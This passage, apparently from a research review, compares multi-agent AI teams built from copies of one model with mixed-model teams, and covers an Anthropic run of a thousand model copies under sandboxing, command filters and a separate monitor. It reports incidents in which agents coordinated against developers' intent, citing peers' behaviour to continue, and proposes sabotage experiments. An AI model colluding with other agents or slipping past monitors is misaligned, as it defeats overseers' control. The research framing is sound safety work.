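A verifier seems to need greater ability than the planner, as well as a different background. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026), teams that used one model for all three roles scored 68 to 73 per cent, no better than a single agent. The strongest team used three models, with GPT-5.4 checking the plans of GLM-5.1. As planners, GPT-5.4 had scored 80.4 per cent and GLM-5.1 had scored 69.9 per cent. A third agent was worth adding only when the verifier was better at planning than the planner.

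### Mixing models under different structures

A few studies vary both the mixture of models and the way a team works. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave teams of three agents 42 tasks, from program design to ethics. The mixed team combined Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the uniform team had three copies of Claude Opus. Each agent wrote an answer, and the team then produced one final answer by the method in the table. The win rate compares this final answer with a single answer from Claude Opus, so 0.50 means no improvement.

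| Team | How it reached a final answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A panel of other models chose the best answer | 0.61 |
| Mixed | Team members voted | 0.51 |
| Mixed | Another model blended the answers | 0.31 |
| Uniform | A panel of other models chose the best answer | 0.50 |

These rates come from judges that did not help choose the answers. The panel that chose the answers rated the mixed team more favorably, at 0.81.

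Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. Suppose a mixed team's answers have an average quality *M* and its best answer has an average quality *O*, while the uniform team's answers have quality *U*. The mixed team comes out ahead only if its method of choosing closes more than

(*U* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

of the gap between an average answer and the best one. If *M* is 60, *U* is 70 and *O* is 80, the method has to close more than half of the gap. Voting on open-ended work may not achieve that, because no two answers match.

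The experiment did not include a uniform team that voted. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that the method of choosing an answer makes no difference to a team of copies because their answers are so similar. If so, the panel adds about 0.10 to the win rate of a mixed team and nothing to that of a uniform one, which is the interaction that "cohesion first" predicts. But this is a weak test of that idea because the agents did not work together and had nothing to gain by defecting, and the panel did not restrain them.

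Other results support starting with a diverse group. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compared teams that voted with teams that debated. With the same amount of computing, making a team more varied consistently helped more than adding copies of the same agent. Across 208 runs in *"Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?"* (2026), mixed groups divided into distinct roles more than uniform groups did, although no roles were assigned. When an agent failed, others compensated.

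Group structure may reduce what diversity adds. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured the variety of a group's ideas with a score that is roughly a count of distinct ideas. Replacing a single model with three different ones raised the score from 2.20 to 2.94 in interdisciplinary groups, but only from 2.29 to 2.62 in groups with a leader. The mixed groups covered only five topics, and the difference between the two gains is about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be chance. A more varied set of ideas is also not necessarily a better one.

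Mechanisms that work for people may not work for AI agents. In a public goods game, players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Letting people pay to fine each other raises contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the same rule produced no gain among AI agents at any model size tested. When Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a computer game, assigning team roles or appointing a chief executive also made little difference to how they worked.

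Technical limits have a clearer effect on behaviour. Kim and colleagues compared roles set only by instructions with roles that the system enforced. Enforcement cut verifiers' attempts to edit the executor's work from 256 to 72. But the share of tasks passed hardly changed, so measuring only success would have missed the effect.

### How developers run large teams

Developers' practice is closer to "cohesion first", at least for large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had a thousand copies of an early Claude Fable 5.2 write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One copy led and 999 helped, and they finished in 28.7 hours.

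The copies worked under several controls:

- Each copy ran in its own closed-off environment with no internet access.
- An automatic filter checked every command and file edit before it took effect.
- A separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.
- The copies claimed tasks and shared notes through a common database.

Anthropic had learned from an earlier proof of the same theorem that structure helps agents work together. The first attempts failed because agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A platform that kept a shared map of the unproved steps solved the problem. The thousand copies succeeded without that platform or a researcher directing them, so more capable models may need less help to coordinate. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparison with a mixed team.

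Mathematics is also an unusually safe field for using copies of one model because, unlike most work, it has proof checkers. A proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules, so it can catch errors that every copy would miss, and the team doesn't need a second model for an independent check.

Recent security incidents support the opposite view, that diversity should come early. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that coordinated even though developers meant them to work separately. In one case, the agents cited their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. Anderson argues that when one copy misbehaves in a given situation, other copies are likely to misbehave too. He therefore wants monitors to be different models from the agents they watch, which he says is already usual, and ideally from a different model family, which is rarer. He also quotes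 a warning from Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that groups could develop dangerous goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

These two positions can be reconciled if a developer uses copies of one model to do the work and a different model to monitor them. The developer then adds diversity to the control mechanism before adding it to the team.

### The missing experiment

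None of these experiments compares uniform and mixed teams both with and without a mechanism that restrains conflict. *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) found that diversity often lowered accuracy, and left open how a team's structure could support diversity. *Silo-Bench* (2026) varied team size, communication and model, but every agent in a team used the same model. *LLM Consortium for Software Design Refinement* (2026) tested all eight combinations of authority, roles and cooperation, but compared same-model reviewers with reviewers from other models in only one of them.

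*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a design closer to what is needed. Pairs of agents negotiate with no set procedure, with a procedure, or with a procedure and automatic checks on their messages, and each version uses both matching and mixed pairs. The same design could work for larger teams in which an agent gains by harming the others.

Anthropic's rewriting task would suit a two-by-two design. Researchers would give three agents conflicting instructions and vary two things: whether the agents are copies of one model or different models, and whether they have a mechanism to help them cooperate. *CoopEval* (2026) describes mechanisms the experiment could use, including a mediator that acts on the agents' behalf and a contract that shares the gains from cooperation. The main measure would be the percentage of runs that end without sabotage.

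What matters is how much more the mechanism helps mixed teams than uniform ones:

interaction = (mixed with − mixed without) − (uniform with − uniform without).

The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented percentages.

| Outcome | Uniform without | Uniform with | Mixed without | Mixed with | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams depend on the mechanism | 60 | 70 | 20 | 70 | 40 |
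| Mixing makes no difference | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 0 |

A negative interaction would also be informative, because it could mean that the mechanism works for copies but breaks down when other models join.

The experiment would have to be large. With 120 runs in each of the four groups, the number Anthropic used for each model, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of about 26 percentage points. Detecting one of 10 points would take nearly 800 runs per group. Researchers would also need several mixtures, each compared with uniform teams of each model in it, so that the result did not depend on one unusually cooperative model. Mythos 5 would be a poor choice for the uniform teams because 98 per cent of its runs already end in a truce, which leaves little room for a mechanism to improve the rate.

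Even a large interaction would show only that mixed teams need a mechanism, not that the mechanism has to come first. To test the order, researchers could compare two methods. In one, they would build the mechanism around copies of one model and then add other models. In the other, they would mix the models first and design the mechanism around the conflicts that appear. If both methods produced equally peaceful teams, the order would matter only for the damage done in the process.
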